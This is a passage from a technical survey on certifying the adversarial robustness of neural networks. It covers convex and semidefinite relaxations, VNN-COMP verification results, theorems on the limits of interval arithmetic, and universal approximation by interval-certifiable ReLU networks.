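The barrier applies only to verifiers that relax each activation on its own and never split cases. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcame it with a tighter relaxation of single neurons that uses a neuron's separate inputs instead of just their weighted sum. In the example above, such a relaxation gives ReLU(x + y) ≤ 1 + y and ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y. Adding these gives h ≤ 2, which is exact, and the neuron in the next layer becomes stable. On a standard set of test networks, the paper's fast algorithm did better than any method subject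 to the barrier could. De Palma's verifier splits cases, so the barrier doesn't explain his results.

Semidefinite relaxations go further by tracking how neurons vary together. If a ReLU has input s and output z, then z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and z(z − s) = 0. The last condition becomes linear if the verifier treats z² and zs as separate variables. The verifier arranges these products in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a convex condition that the true products always satisfy.

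*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (Maleki, Sadig and colleagues, 2026) compared three relaxations on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at a radius of 0.1. PGD attacks failed on 90.00 percent of the images.

| Relaxation | Certified (percent) | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 12.31 | not reported |
| Second-order cone | 52.31 | 0.31 |
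| Semidefinite | 86.15 | 328.98 |

The linear relaxation left 77.69 percent of the images undecided, and the semidefinite relaxation proved that 95 percent of those were robust. For this network, nearly all the missing certificates were therefore due to the looseness of the linear relaxation. However, the network was trained with a semidefinite regulariser, which favours the semidefinite verifier, so that verifier might certify a smaller share of the undecided images for an adversarially trained network.

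The method also scales badly. The matrix for this small network has about 1.6 million entries, and a full matrix for a network with 100,000 neurons would have about ten billion. The second-order-cone method of Maleki and colleagues saves time by keeping at most 32 products per layer. They also tried the faster relaxations first and used the semidefinite one only for the classes that remained unresolved. This reached the same 86.15 percent in 45 minutes per image, which is still far too long for a test set of 10,000.

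On small networks from certified training, the second-order-cone method certified about as many images as α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier that grew out of Beta-CROWN. But on one of these networks, an MNIST model trained with CROWN-IBP for a radius of 0.1, the method certified far fewer images when the radius increased. It certified 94.33 percent of 300 images at 0.1 but only 8.00 percent at 0.15, where 32.00 percent withstood PGD and α,β-CROWN ran out of memory.

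### Results from the verification competitions

The verification competition VNN-COMP runs all the tools on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered the 2025 edition, which had 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in the extended track. α,β-CROWN won that year and again in 2026, when it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular-track instances, or 93.8 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

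Verifiers have improved a lot. Salman and colleagues note that Reluplex, an early exact verifier, could take several hours to find the smallest harmful perturbation for one input of a 300-neuron network. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances of an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, whose networks also have 300 neurons, within a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

But the 93.8 percent is weak evidence about adversarially trained image classifiers, because almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark of tiny text classifiers, and many of the other networks have only a few inputs. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 instances for VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those instances allow changes to just one pixel.

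A more relevant benchmark uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP, three of them wider versions of CNN7. Before the competition, the benchmark's author ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 attempts, even though the networks had received certified training.

Timeouts were most common on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The ordinary CNN7 had 66.04 percent certified accuracy and timed out on 6.58 percent of the images, while the wider network had 60.28 percent certified accuracy and timed out on 14.33 percent. If about 40 percent of the wider network's timeouts turned out to be robust, it would match the ordinary network's current certified accuracy. A stronger verifier could therefore change which network has the higher certified accuracy. It would matter much less at 8/255, where both networks timed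 out on only about 1.3 percent of the images.

The competition used 60 instances from these six networks and deliberately included hard ones. α,β-CROWN, the best tool in the competition, solved 38 of them, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. It could not solve the other 22, even though the networks' training was meant to make them easy to verify.

### Are the undecided inputs robust?

Exact verification of small networks offers the most direct evidence of what stronger verifiers can recover. For one MNIST classifier at a radius of 0.1, *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found adversarial examples for 4.38 percent of the test images and proved the rest robust. Across the networks it considered, the exact method found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack, so some images that survive an attack are still vulnerable.

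The tiny text classifiers in VNN-COMP are a better test of the optimistic explanation because they were trained with a form of PGD. These networks have 30 inputs and 128 hidden neurons. Two tools settled all 1,080 instances, proving 418 robust and finding counterexamples for the other 662. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples with PGD alone, also found 662. Every instance that survived its attack was therefore robust, but SuperSimple's own bounds proved only 161 of the 418, so the optimistic explanation is correct for these networks.

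Robustness is much harder to prove or disprove for image classifiers, but the competition has some evidence there too. One benchmark contains two small vision transformers, each with about 70,000 parameters, one of which was trained only with PGD. That network was trained at radius 2/255, but the benchmark sets the verification radius at 1/255. It excludes images for which PGD with 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example and images that simple bounds could already prove robust, and keeps 100 of the rest for each network.

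α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200, so at least 23 of its proofs must belong to the PGD-trained network. No tool found a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but the organisers can catch a false proof only if someone produces a counterexample, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its result needs confirmation.

α,β-CROWN also proved 66 of 72 properties of an adversarially trained object detector. This was a fairly weak kind of robustness, since it was enough for one predicted box to keep identifying the object.

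Researchers can build networks on which PGD is badly misleading. SoundnessBench, another part of the competition, contains counterexamples deliberately hidden from such attacks. SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 instances. Ordinary adversarial training, however, is not designed to hide counterexamples in this way.

The results on the small networks make it plausible that many of the undecided images on an adversarially trained CNN7 are robust. They don't show how many, because CNN7 has thousands of times as many parameters as the text classifiers, and an attack on it has to search over 3,072 pixel values instead of 30 inputs.

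## What interval arithmetic cannot prove

Training a network for tight interval bounds works well only if some networks are both accurate and provably robust using interval arithmetic. In *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved that no such network exists for some very simple data, even though other networks classify the same data robustly. They concluded that this explains why provably robust networks lag in practice. But the theorems depend on conditions that image benchmarks don't impose.

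### Points with alternating labels

Mirman and colleagues call their first dataset "flips". Point i lies at 2i on a line and has the label (−1)^i. The sign of the network's single output is the predicted label. A network is provably α-robust on k flips if, for every i from 1 to k, interval arithmetic on [2i − α, 2i + α] gives only outputs with the correct sign, and the network's output at 2i is exactly 1 or −1.

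For any α above 0 and up to 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer, however many neurons it has, is provably α-robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more flips, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The limit applies from 9 flips when α = 0.5 and from 25 when α = 0.1.

A case with three flips shows how interval arithmetic loses precision. The function 1 − |y − 4| has the right sign at every point less than 1 away from 2, 4 or 6. The table gives the function's true range within 0.5 of each of these three points, then the ranges that interval arithmetic computes for three networks that all equal the function for y ≥ 0.

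| Network | Around 2 | Around 4 | Around 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [−1.5, −0.5] | [0.5, 1] | [−1.5, −0.5] |
| ReLU(y) − 2·ReLU(y − 4) − 3 | [−1.5, −0.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−2.5, 0.5] |
| 5 − ReLU(y) − 2·ReLU(4 − y) | [−2.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1.5] | [−1.5, −0.5] |
| 1 − ReLU(y − 4) − ReLU(4 − y) | [−1.5, −0.5] | [0, 1] | [−1.5, −0.5] |

Both neurons in ReLU(y) − 2·ReLU(y − 4) − 3 face right, meaning each is zero up to a point, its kink, and active beyond it. Around y = 6 both are active, with slopes of 1 and −2. The true slope is −1, but interval arithmetic adds the sizes of the slopes, so the computed range is as wide as if the slope were 3. Neither neuron is unstable there, so intervals can lose precision even where the network is linear.

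In 5 − ReLU(y) − 2·ReLU(4 − y), the neuron with its kink at 4 is active below 4, and the loss of precision moves from 6 to 2. The last network in the table has one neuron active on each side of 4 and fails only narrowly, because its lower bound around 4 is zero instead of positive. Making the network flat around 4 fixes this. The network 1 − (4/3)·ReLU(y − 4.5) − (4/3)·ReLU(3.5 − y) is provably 0.5-robust on all three flips.

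The loss accumulates as the number of flips increases. Mirman and colleagues prove this by induction, sorting neurons by the direction they face and the sign of their output weight. A shorter argument uses only the neurons with negative output weights, which bend the graph downwards at their kinks.

At a flip with label 1, the output is exactly 1. To compute the lower bound, interval arithmetic uses the most negative value that each of these neurons can take on the interval. If a neuron is active at the flip, that value is lower than its value at the flip by α times the size of its slope. So the lower bound is at most 1 − αS, where S is the sum of the slope sizes of these neurons that are active at the flip. A proof needs a positive lower bound, so it requires S < 1/α.

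Between a flip labelled −1 and the next flip, labelled 1, the output rises by 2 over a distance of 2, then falls by 2 over the same distance. The slope must therefore be at least 1 somewhere before the peak and at most −1 somewhere after it. Only neurons with negative output weights can lower the slope from left to right, so the slope sizes of those with kinks near this peak must add up to at least 2. Each of these neurons stays active at every flip further in the direction it faces.

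With nine flips, the label is 1 at 4, 8, 12 and 16. The downward bends around 8 and 12 require slope sizes that total at least 4, and each neuron involved is active at either 4 or 16, so S is at least 2 at one of those two points. With α = 0.5, the lower bound there is at most 1 − 0.5 · 2 = 0. With 25 flips, there are ten inner peaks, so S is at least 10 at one end, and the lower bound there is at most 0 with α = 0.1.

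This argument works only if the output must be exactly 1 at each positive flip, and the theorem fails if only the sign matters. For example, a network can add a constant of −1 to eight right-facing neurons with kinks at 2.5, 4.5 and so on up to 16.5, and output weights of 2, −8, 24, −72, 216, −648, 1944 and −5832. Each neuron contributes nothing until the previous flip's interval ends, and then its contribution rises or falls steeply enough to outweigh all the earlier terms. Interval arithmetic gives [1, 3] around 4 and [−11, −1] around 6, and it proves the right sign at all nine flips with α = 0.5.

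The same method works for any number of flips and any α below 1. The one-layer theorem therefore doesn't stop a network from classifying the flips by sign, but the weights in this construction soon become enormous. The 2021 abstract leaves out the condition on the outputs. The abstract of the published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), doesn't mention the one-layer limit.

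### Three points and any network

The more general theorem is that no ReLU network is "completely provable" on a dataset of just three points, −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, 1 and −1. It holds for networks of any depth, width and layout, including convolutional ones.

Let δ be half the smallest distance between two data points; here, δ = 1. A network is completely robust if, for every radius ε below δ, its output has the right sign everywhere within ε of each data point. It is completely provable if interval arithmetic also proves this at every such radius. The same network must therefore pass at radii of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on.

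A completely robust network's output is negative just to the left of −1 and positive just to the right. Because the output is continuous, it must be 0 at −1, and for the same reason it must be 0 at 1. The proof then uses the theorem that if a ReLU network gives the same output at two inputs, there is some box strictly inside the one they span for which interval arithmetic computes a range that includes that output.

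Here, that box is an interval strictly between −1 and 1, and its computed range contains 0. The box fits inside [−ε, ε] for some ε below 1. Enlarging an input interval never shrinks the computed range, so the range for [−ε, ε] also contains 0, and interval arithmetic can't prove that the output is positive within ε of the middle point.

This also explains why no ReLU network that computes |x| has a precise interval analysis, meaning one that returns the true range on every interval. The function equals 1 at both −1 and 1. For any such network, there is an interval strictly between −1 and 1 on which the computed range still includes 1, even though the true maximum there is below 1.

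The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how this happens. Its two neurons output (1, 0) for x = 1 and (0, 1) for x = −1. Both pairs add up to 1, and so does their midpoint (½, ½), although no input produces it. On the interval [−½, ½], each neuron ranges over [0, ½], so interval arithmetic includes (½, ½) among the possible pairs and computes a maximum of 1, although the true maximum is ½.

Any other network for |x| must also give −1 and 1 the same output at some stage. Apart from ignoring an input, a ReLU network can merge two values only by adding numbers or by setting negative ones to zero. In either case, the midpoint of the two values gives the same result. The proof then works backwards through the layers to show that interval arithmetic reaches this result from a strictly smaller box of inputs.

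In the published version, Mirman and colleagues describe this as a limit on non-invertible functions. That is too broad if taken literally, because ReLU maps every negative number to 0 and interval arithmetic still handles it exactly. The problem arises when a function takes the same value at two points and a different value somewhere between them, as every function of one variable does if it both rises and falls. By contrast, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks Under Convex Relaxations* that every monotone, continuous, piecewise linear function on an interval has a ReLU network with a precise interval analysis.

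Interval arithmetic has the same weakness outside neural networks. *Simplest Polynomial for Which Naive (Straightforward) Interval Computations Cannot Be Exact* notes that for some polynomials, no way of rewriting the formula gives the exact range.

The three-point result shows a failure of the proof method, since a network with one hidden layer can be completely robust on the same data. One example is 1 − ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y), which equals 1 − |y|, so it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. On [−ε, ε], interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 2ε, so it proves the middle point robust only for radii below 0.5.

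Mirman and colleagues extend this to any finite set of labelled points on a line. They use three ReLUs to build a triangular bump over each point, upwards for label 1 and downwards for label −1. Each bump extends on both sides by the smallest distance between any two points. The sum of the bumps has the right sign everywhere within a radius of less than half that distance around each point.

### What complete provability requires

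The general theorem depends entirely on completeness, because for any fixed radius below 1 there is a network that interval arithmetic can prove robust on the three points. The step function of Baader and colleagues is enough to build one. It uses two ReLUs in sequence:

step(y) = β − ReLU(β − (β/(q − p)) · ReLU(y − p)).

This function is 0 up to p, rises linearly to β at q, and stays at β after that. The input y appears only once and every operation is monotone, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range.

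For a radius of 0.9, the network can use β = 2 and two steps, one rising between inputs −1.1 and −0.9 and the other between 0.9 and 1.1. Its output is −1 plus the left step minus the right step. This equals −1 on [−2.9, −1.1], 1 on [−0.9, 0.9] and −1 on [1.1, 2.9], and interval arithmetic computes these outputs exactly. Interval arithmetic can prove robustness for any radius below 0.95, where its lower bound around the middle point reaches 0, but the network is robust at every radius below 1.

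Steeper steps can bring the provable radius arbitrarily close to 1. A network built this way for radius α needs a slope of 1/(1 − α), which is 10 for a radius of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. The theorem rules out a single network that works for all radii below 1, because its steps would have to be infinitely steep.

With more steps, the same design works for any number of flips and outputs exactly 1 and −1. A second hidden layer is therefore enough to overcome the one-layer limit, even under the original definition.

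### From the theorems to the practical gap

Mirman and colleagues present their results as "explaining the provable training gap", by which they mean the difference between about 60 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the clean accuracy of over 95 percent of the best ordinary networks. This gap is wider than the one between certified and attacked accuracy, but the theorems are weak evidence about either gap.

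Image benchmarks test a fixed radius, and the three-point theorem is relevant only when that radius is close to half the distance between differently labelled images. At a radius of 8/255, the balls around two CIFAR-10 images touch only if the images differ by at most 16 brightness steps in each of their 3,072 values. Photographs of different kinds of object are very unlikely to be that similar, though Mirman and colleagues don't report these distances for any image dataset.

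Comparing MNIST with CIFAR-10 gives a rough check on whether closeness between classes causes the gap. MNIST pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so no two digits are more than 1 apart, and the benchmark radius of 0.3 is at least 60 percent of half the distance between any two of them. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 8/255 would reach that share only if two photographs of different classes differed by no more than about 27 brightness steps at every pixel. If closeness caused the gap, MNIST should probably have the larger one, but the best certified network trails EDAC by only about one point on MNIST and by about seven on CIFAR-10. This comparison is suggestive at best, because MNIST is also easier in other ways.

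The one-layer limit doesn't apply to deep networks such as CNN7, and it doesn't limit what a complete verifier can prove. The best certified results don't depend on interval proofs. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, plain interval bounds prove almost none of the images that a complete verifier certifies.

Preliminary experiments by Mirman and colleagues also count against their explanation. They note that their theorems don't carry over to activation functions that both rise and fall, such as the absolute value. If the theorems described the main obstacle, replacing ReLU with such an activation should have helped, but the resulting networks were no easier to train or to prove robust. Mirman and colleagues suspect that a more general version of their theorems holds, but a cause unrelated to the theorems would explain the result at least as well.

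Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion more directly in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, writing that "no such fundamental limit exists" on the accuracy of provably robust networks. For real-valued networks, they rely on earlier positive results, including *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, a 2020 paper by the same three researchers who proved the limits. That paper shows that interval bounds can come arbitrarily close to a continuous function's true range, which is compatible with the bounds never being exact everywhere.

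Hwang and colleagues accept that exact interval analysis is impossible for some simple functions of real numbers. But computers store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of digits, so a network has only finitely many inputs. They prove that for any function on inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network reproduces the rounded function and has exact interval bounds on every box. Their construction uses rounding errors to make the output jump between one floating-point number and the next, which a continuous function can't do. Scaling the three points down to fit this range makes them completely provable.

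A second theorem applies this to classifiers. If any classifier is robust at a given radius on a set of inputs, there is a floating-point network that makes the same predictions on those inputs and that interval arithmetic can prove robust at that radius. So if the network can be any size, the best possible accuracy certified by interval arithmetic equals the best possible true robust accuracy. The theorem shows only that such a network exists. Its construction adds a separate subnetwork for every box of inputs in certain sets, which would be far too many for images, and the theorem gives no method for finding a good network by training.

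Baader and Vechev, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, do not seem to consider the matter settled either. In their 2023 paper with Müller and Mao, they still call the accuracy gap between robust and conventional networks "poorly understood". Baader and colleagues also note that training with intervals consistently gives better results than training with tighter relaxations, which is surprising if the limits of interval arithmetic are what hold certified networks back.

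The limits in the theorems may still reduce the accuracy of networks of limited size. The constructions that avoid these limits need steep slopes, rapidly growing weights, extra layers or a huge number of neurons, and a network like CNN7 may not be able to use them and still classify images well. Neither the impossibility theorems nor the existence results measure how much accuracy would be lost.

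## Universal approximation by interval-certifiable networks

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for every continuous function there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as desired and whose interval bounds are almost exact. They later published their limits on interval arithmetic.

The classical universal approximation theorem, from 1989, concerns single points. For any continuous function f on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, some neural network with one hidden layer gives an output within δ of f(x) at every x in the region.

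The interval version replaces points with boxes. Let l and u be the smallest and largest values of f on a box B, and let n#(B) be the interval that interval arithmetic computes for a network n on B. For every δ above 0, some ReLU network n satisfies

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

for every box B in the region. The computed interval therefore overshoots the true range of f by at most δ at each end, and it falls short by at most δ. It can fall short because n only approximates f. A point is a box of zero width, so the classical theorem is a special case.

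The two theorems differ because networks that compute the same function can have very different interval bounds. Take a ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Both of these networks compute it exactly:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

On [0, 2], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 2] for the first network and the true range, [0, 1], for the second, in which x appears only once. Both networks satisfy the classical theorem, and a complete verifier could verify the true range of either. Baader, Mirman and Vechev note that the classical theorem would be enough with such a verifier.

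The result applies to a classifier with several classes if each class's score is defined as its logit minus the largest other logit. If the correct class has a margin of at least μ > 0 throughout the ball around an image, it scores at least μ there and every other class scores at most −μ. A network that approximates these scores within some δ < μ is then provably robust on that image. Because a test set is finite, its robust images have a smallest margin μ, so one δ works for all of them. In principle, then, every classifier has a counterpart whose certified accuracy under plain interval analysis equals the original's true robust accuracy on that test set. Such a counterpart exists even for the PGD-trained CNN7, for which current verifiers prove almost no robustness.

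### Slices, bumps and clipping

The proof builds the network explicitly. The example is f(x) = −x³ + 3x on [−2, 2], with tolerance δ = 1.6. The function falls from 2 to −2, climbs back to 2 at x = 1, and falls to −2 again.

The construction starts by cutting the range of f into layers of height δ/2, which here means five layers of 0.8. Each layer defines a slice of the function. The slice is 0 where f lies below the layer, equals the layer's full height where f lies above it, and follows f in between. The minimum of f plus all the slices gives back f. A subnetwork with outputs between 0 and 1 then stands in for each slice:

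n(x) = min f + (δ/2) · (n₀(x) + n₁(x) + … ).

The construction then lays a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 over one grid step. For each slice, it considers every box on which f stays at least one full layer above the slice's top edge. It encloses each such box in the smallest grid rectangle and places a bump there, a small network that outputs 1 on the rectangle and drops to 0 before the next grid line. With several inputs, the bump is the minimum of one ramp for each side of the rectangle, and a tree of small ReLU networks computes that minimum.

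Bumps over single grid cells are enough for a pointwise proof, but not for boxes that span several cells. Suppose f is high on all of [0, 2], with one bump over [0, 1] and another over [1, 2]. Each bump is 0 somewhere on [0, 2], so interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] for each and a lower bound of 0 for the sum, although at every point at least one bump equals 1. A third bump over all of [0, 2] fixes this because its interval is exactly [1, 1], which raises the interval for the sum to [1, 3].

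The sum is now too large, so the last step clips it with 1 − ReLU(1 − z), which reduces values above 1 to 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. Interval arithmetic computes the exact range of this expression, so [1, 3] becomes [1, 1]. Clipping also keeps errors from accumulating, since no slice can contribute more than its own height.

On any box, slices more than a layer below the minimum of f contribute exactly 1, and those more than a layer above its maximum contribute exactly 0. Only slices near the minimum or maximum can be wrong, and together they shift each bound by at most two layers, or δ.

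In the illustration, the true range of f on [−1, 1] is [−2, 2], and the network's interval is [−2, 1.2]. Because f never rises a full layer above the top slice, that slice has no bumps, and the upper bound is too low for f. A certificate concerns only the network, though, and the bound is sound for the network because its output never exceeds 1.2.

### How large these networks are

Baader, Mirman and Vechev leave the size of the network for future work, but it is easy to estimate for their example, a cubic. A grid step of 1/11 is small enough at the ends of the cubic's range, where it is steepest. Following their construction literally then gives 595 bumps. Each bump takes seven ReLUs, so the network has about 4,200 ReLUs.

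Most of those bumps are redundant, because a bump over a long interval also serves every box inside it. Keeping only the longest ones leaves two per slice for four slices, and the network shrinks to 60 ReLUs. For comparison, three ReLUs are enough for the classical theorem at the same tolerance. The network

2 − 4·ReLU(x + 2) + 6·ReLU(x + 1) − 6·ReLU(x − 1)

stays within 1.13 of the cubic everywhere. (Its interval bounds are poor. On [−1, 1] they are [−10, 10], while its true range is [−2, 2].)

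The number of possible rectangles grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If the grid has M steps along each side of the region, there are (M + 1)(M + 2)/2 ways to choose a lower and an upper grid line in one dimension, so with m inputs there are ((M + 1)(M + 2)/2)^m possible rectangles.

| Inputs | Possible bumps per slice, 10 grid steps | Possible bumps per slice, 20 grid steps |
|---|---|---|
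| 1 | 66 | 231 |
| 2 | 4,356 | 53,361 |
| 3 | 287,496 | 12,326,391 |
| 10 | about 10^18 | about 4 × 10^23 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | about 10^5590 | about 10^7261 |

For a function of bounded slope, halving δ doubles both the number of slices and the number of grid steps. The upper bound on the total number of bumps therefore grows roughly as (1/δ)^(2m + 1). Halving δ multiplies this bound by about 8 with one input and about 32 with two.

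These neuron counts are upper bounds for one construction, and a better one might need far fewer, given the drop from 4,200 to 60. Grid-based constructions for pointwise approximation also grow exponentially with the number of inputs, but the interval version grows faster because it needs bumps over whole rectangles as well as single cells.

### Other activation functions and a cheaper bump

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem beyond ReLU to all squashable activation functions. An activation function is squashable if it never decreases and levels off at two different values on the far left and far right, or if copies of it can be combined into a function that does. Sigmoid and tanh meet the first condition, and ReLU meets the second because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is flat at 0, rises to 1 and stays there.

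Multiplying the input of such a function by a large number squeezes the rise into a narrow band, so it becomes almost a step. The difference between two shifted steps is close to 1 on an interval and close to 0 outside it. For a rectangle, Wang and colleagues add up these differences over all input dimensions and apply another step, whose output is close to 1 only if the point lies within the rectangle in every dimension.

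This avoids the tree of minimums, which is the most awkward part of the original proof. The original bumps need very steep sides because interval arithmetic loses precision at each minimum. With 3,072 inputs, a side has to fall from 1 to 0 within 1/16,384 of a grid step.

With ReLU, the new bump uses 4m + 2 neurons in four layers, compared with 10m − 3 neurons and a depth of 3 + log₂ m for the old one. For a CIFAR-10 image, this reduces the count from 30,717 neurons to 12,290 per bump, but it doesn't reduce the number of bumps. A general squashable function never quite reaches its limiting values, so the slices have to be thinner, with a height of δ/3 instead of δ/2.

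### Why finding them is hard

Wang and colleagues also asked whether a better construction could avoid the exponential growth. They studied an easier problem called range approximation, which takes a network whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1 and asks for an interval whose ends are within δ of the ends of the network's true range. A single interval pass through an interval-certifiable version of the network solves this problem.

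If δ is at least 1/2, the answer [1/2, 1/2] is always acceptable. For any smaller δ, the problem is both NP-hard and coNP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose maximum is above 1/2 + δ if the formula has a solution and at most 1/2 − δ if it has none. Even a rough estimate of the range is therefore enough to determine whether the formula has a solution, so accepting approximate answers doesn't make this problem easy, as it does for many hard optimisation problems.

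Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure converts every network into an interval-certifiable one. An interval pass runs in polynomial time, so such a procedure would make it possible to verify any network in polynomial time, and that problem is NP-hard.

The same kind of formula suggests that even a slow conversion often won't produce a small network. With an extra input for every possible three-variable clause, which switches the clause on or off, one network of moderate size can evaluate every such formula on m variables. Suppose this network had an interval-certifiable counterpart of moderate size, with weights of moderate length. Someone could then set the switches to select a formula, let the variables range over [0, 1], and use one interval pass to determine whether the formula has a solution. Finding the counterpart might take a long time, but it would then solve every formula on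 m variables quickly. Most complexity theorists doubt that such small universal solvers exist, so some small networks probably have no small certifiable counterpart.

Both arguments concern the worst case, and the certifiable counterpart of an image classifier may be much easier to find.

### What changes with floating-point numbers

The theorems above assume exact real arithmetic, and both constructions can fail on a computer. The subnetwork for the minimum of two numbers gives a wrong answer when one is so small that adding it to the other changes nothing. The multipliers that sharpen the steps can exceed the largest number the computer can store.

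The exact floating-point theorem of Hwang and colleagues uses a different construction that avoids both problems. Unlike the real-valued theorems, it doesn't require the target function to be continuous, and it allows almost any activation function in common use, even the identity. With real numbers, a network with identity activations can compute only a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, but in floating-point arithmetic, rounding errors make the network nonlinear enough to represent any rounded function.

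The number of boxes is finite but enormous. There are about 2.1 billion single-precision numbers between −1 and 1, which give about 2.3 × 10^18 intervals for a single input. The construction may need a subnetwork for each box at each output level. For a fixed number of inputs, its depth doesn't depend on the target function, so it handles more complex functions by using wider layers.

The floating-point theorem removes the objection that existence proofs over the real numbers might not apply to actual computers, but it doesn't make the question of network size any easier.

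### How the positive and negative theorems fit together

The earlier positive results are consistent with both the gap observed in practice and the impossibility theorems, although Mirman and colleagues write that these results "even contradict" the gap.

The three-point theorem of Mirman and colleagues concerns a single network that must be provable at every radius below 1. The function 1 − |y| is robust on the three points, and its minimum within ε of the middle point is 1 − ε. An approximation within δ is therefore provable at that point whenever δ is below 1 − ε. A radius of 0.9 requires a δ below 0.1, and a radius of 0.99 requires a δ below 0.01. Each radius below 1 has a network that is provable at that radius, but no positive δ is small enough for every such radius.

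A positive margin is possible exactly when the closed regions stay at least some fixed distance apart. Wang and colleagues include this condition in their theorem on provably robust classifiers by requiring that no point in any of the balls lie exactly on the decision boundary. Image benchmarks have a finite test set and a fixed radius, so images that are truly robust meet the requirement.

Even here, the general construction needs about 60 slices and several hundred ReLUs for a radius of 0.9, while four ReLUs arranged as two steep steps are enough.

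The classical theorem holds for one hidden layer, but the interval version does not, because one-layer networks can handle only a limited number of alternating labels, or flips. For example, no one-layer network can approximate a zigzag of slope 1 that passes through nine flips at 2, 4, …, 18 within 0.1 on every box.

The slope-counting argument for nine flips still applies. The network may miss each flip by up to 0.1, so it must rise or fall by at least 1.8 between neighbouring flips, instead of 2. At the peak at 4 or the one at 16, the slope sizes of the active downward-bending neurons must therefore add up to at least 1.8.

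On the interval within 0.5 of that peak, the network's lower bound would be at most 1.1 − 0.5 · 1.8 = 0.2. The zigzag's minimum there is 0.5, so the theorem requires a lower bound of at least 0.4, and the approximation is therefore impossible.

The universal constructions avoid the problem by nesting one ReLU inside another, as the clip does.

### Existence, size and search

Papers on certified training often ask whether interval-certifiable networks are "expressive" enough, which runs together three questions with different answers.

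The theorems prove only that some interval-certifiable network can match the robustness of a given classifier. If no known classifier is robust on 80 percent of CIFAR-10 images, the theorems don't provide one.

Nobody knows whether accurate interval-certifiable networks exist at a practical size. The constructions give impractically large upper bounds on the size needed, and the complexity argument rules out small counterparts only for some unusual functions. The best evidence is experimental and gives only a lower bound on what is achievable. Plain intervals certify the IBP-trained CNN7 on more than half of the CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255. Some other choice of its 10 million weights might reach 70 percent, and no theorem in this section rules this out.

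These results don't settle whether gradient descent can find such a network. The hardness result concerns converting a given network, whereas training can settle on any network that classifies well, so it doesn't prove that training must fail. Mirman and colleagues cite a proof that training with interval propagation converges with high probability, but convergence doesn't guarantee high accuracy on new images. The existence proofs are of little help in training, because their bumps are flat almost everywhere and extremely steep in between, so a gradient would rarely indicate which way to move one.

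Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if training fails to find a certifiable network as good as an existing one, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. This holds for a fixed set of images and a known target function. In practice, training uses only a sample of labelled images, and a network can be large enough and well optimised on that sample but still do badly on the test set.

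## What tighter convex relaxations can and cannot express

Tighter convex relaxations keep some of the information about shared inputs that interval arithmetic discards. Baader and colleagues worked out which functions each common relaxation can analyse exactly, and the tighter relaxations can analyse more functions. However, training with tighter relaxations often produces worse networks than training with intervals.

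### Four ways to bound a ReLU

The relaxations differ mainly in how they treat an unstable ReLU, whose input v lies between a negative l and a positive u. Intervals give

0 ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u.

DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN, lets both bounds depend on v:

λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), with λ = 0 or 1.

It chooses λ = 1 if u is larger than |l| and λ = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the two lines. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower bounds:

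max(0, v) ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

When a ReLU's input lies in [−1, 1], the region that contains its graph has an area of 2 with intervals, 1 with DeepPoly and 0.5 with the triangle relaxation. The triangle is the tightest relaxation that uses only a single neuron's input and output, but its number of constraints can grow exponentially with depth.

A multi-neuron relaxation bounds several neurons of a layer together. The tightest version uses the convex hull of their joint inputs and outputs, the smallest convex region containing every combination that can occur. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs zero. For x in [−1, 1], intervals and DeepPoly both give an output range of [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives [−0.5, 0.5] because it still allows different values for the two identical neurons. In the joint convex hull the two neurons' outputs are always equal,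 so the multi-neuron bound is exactly zero.

### Functions of one variable

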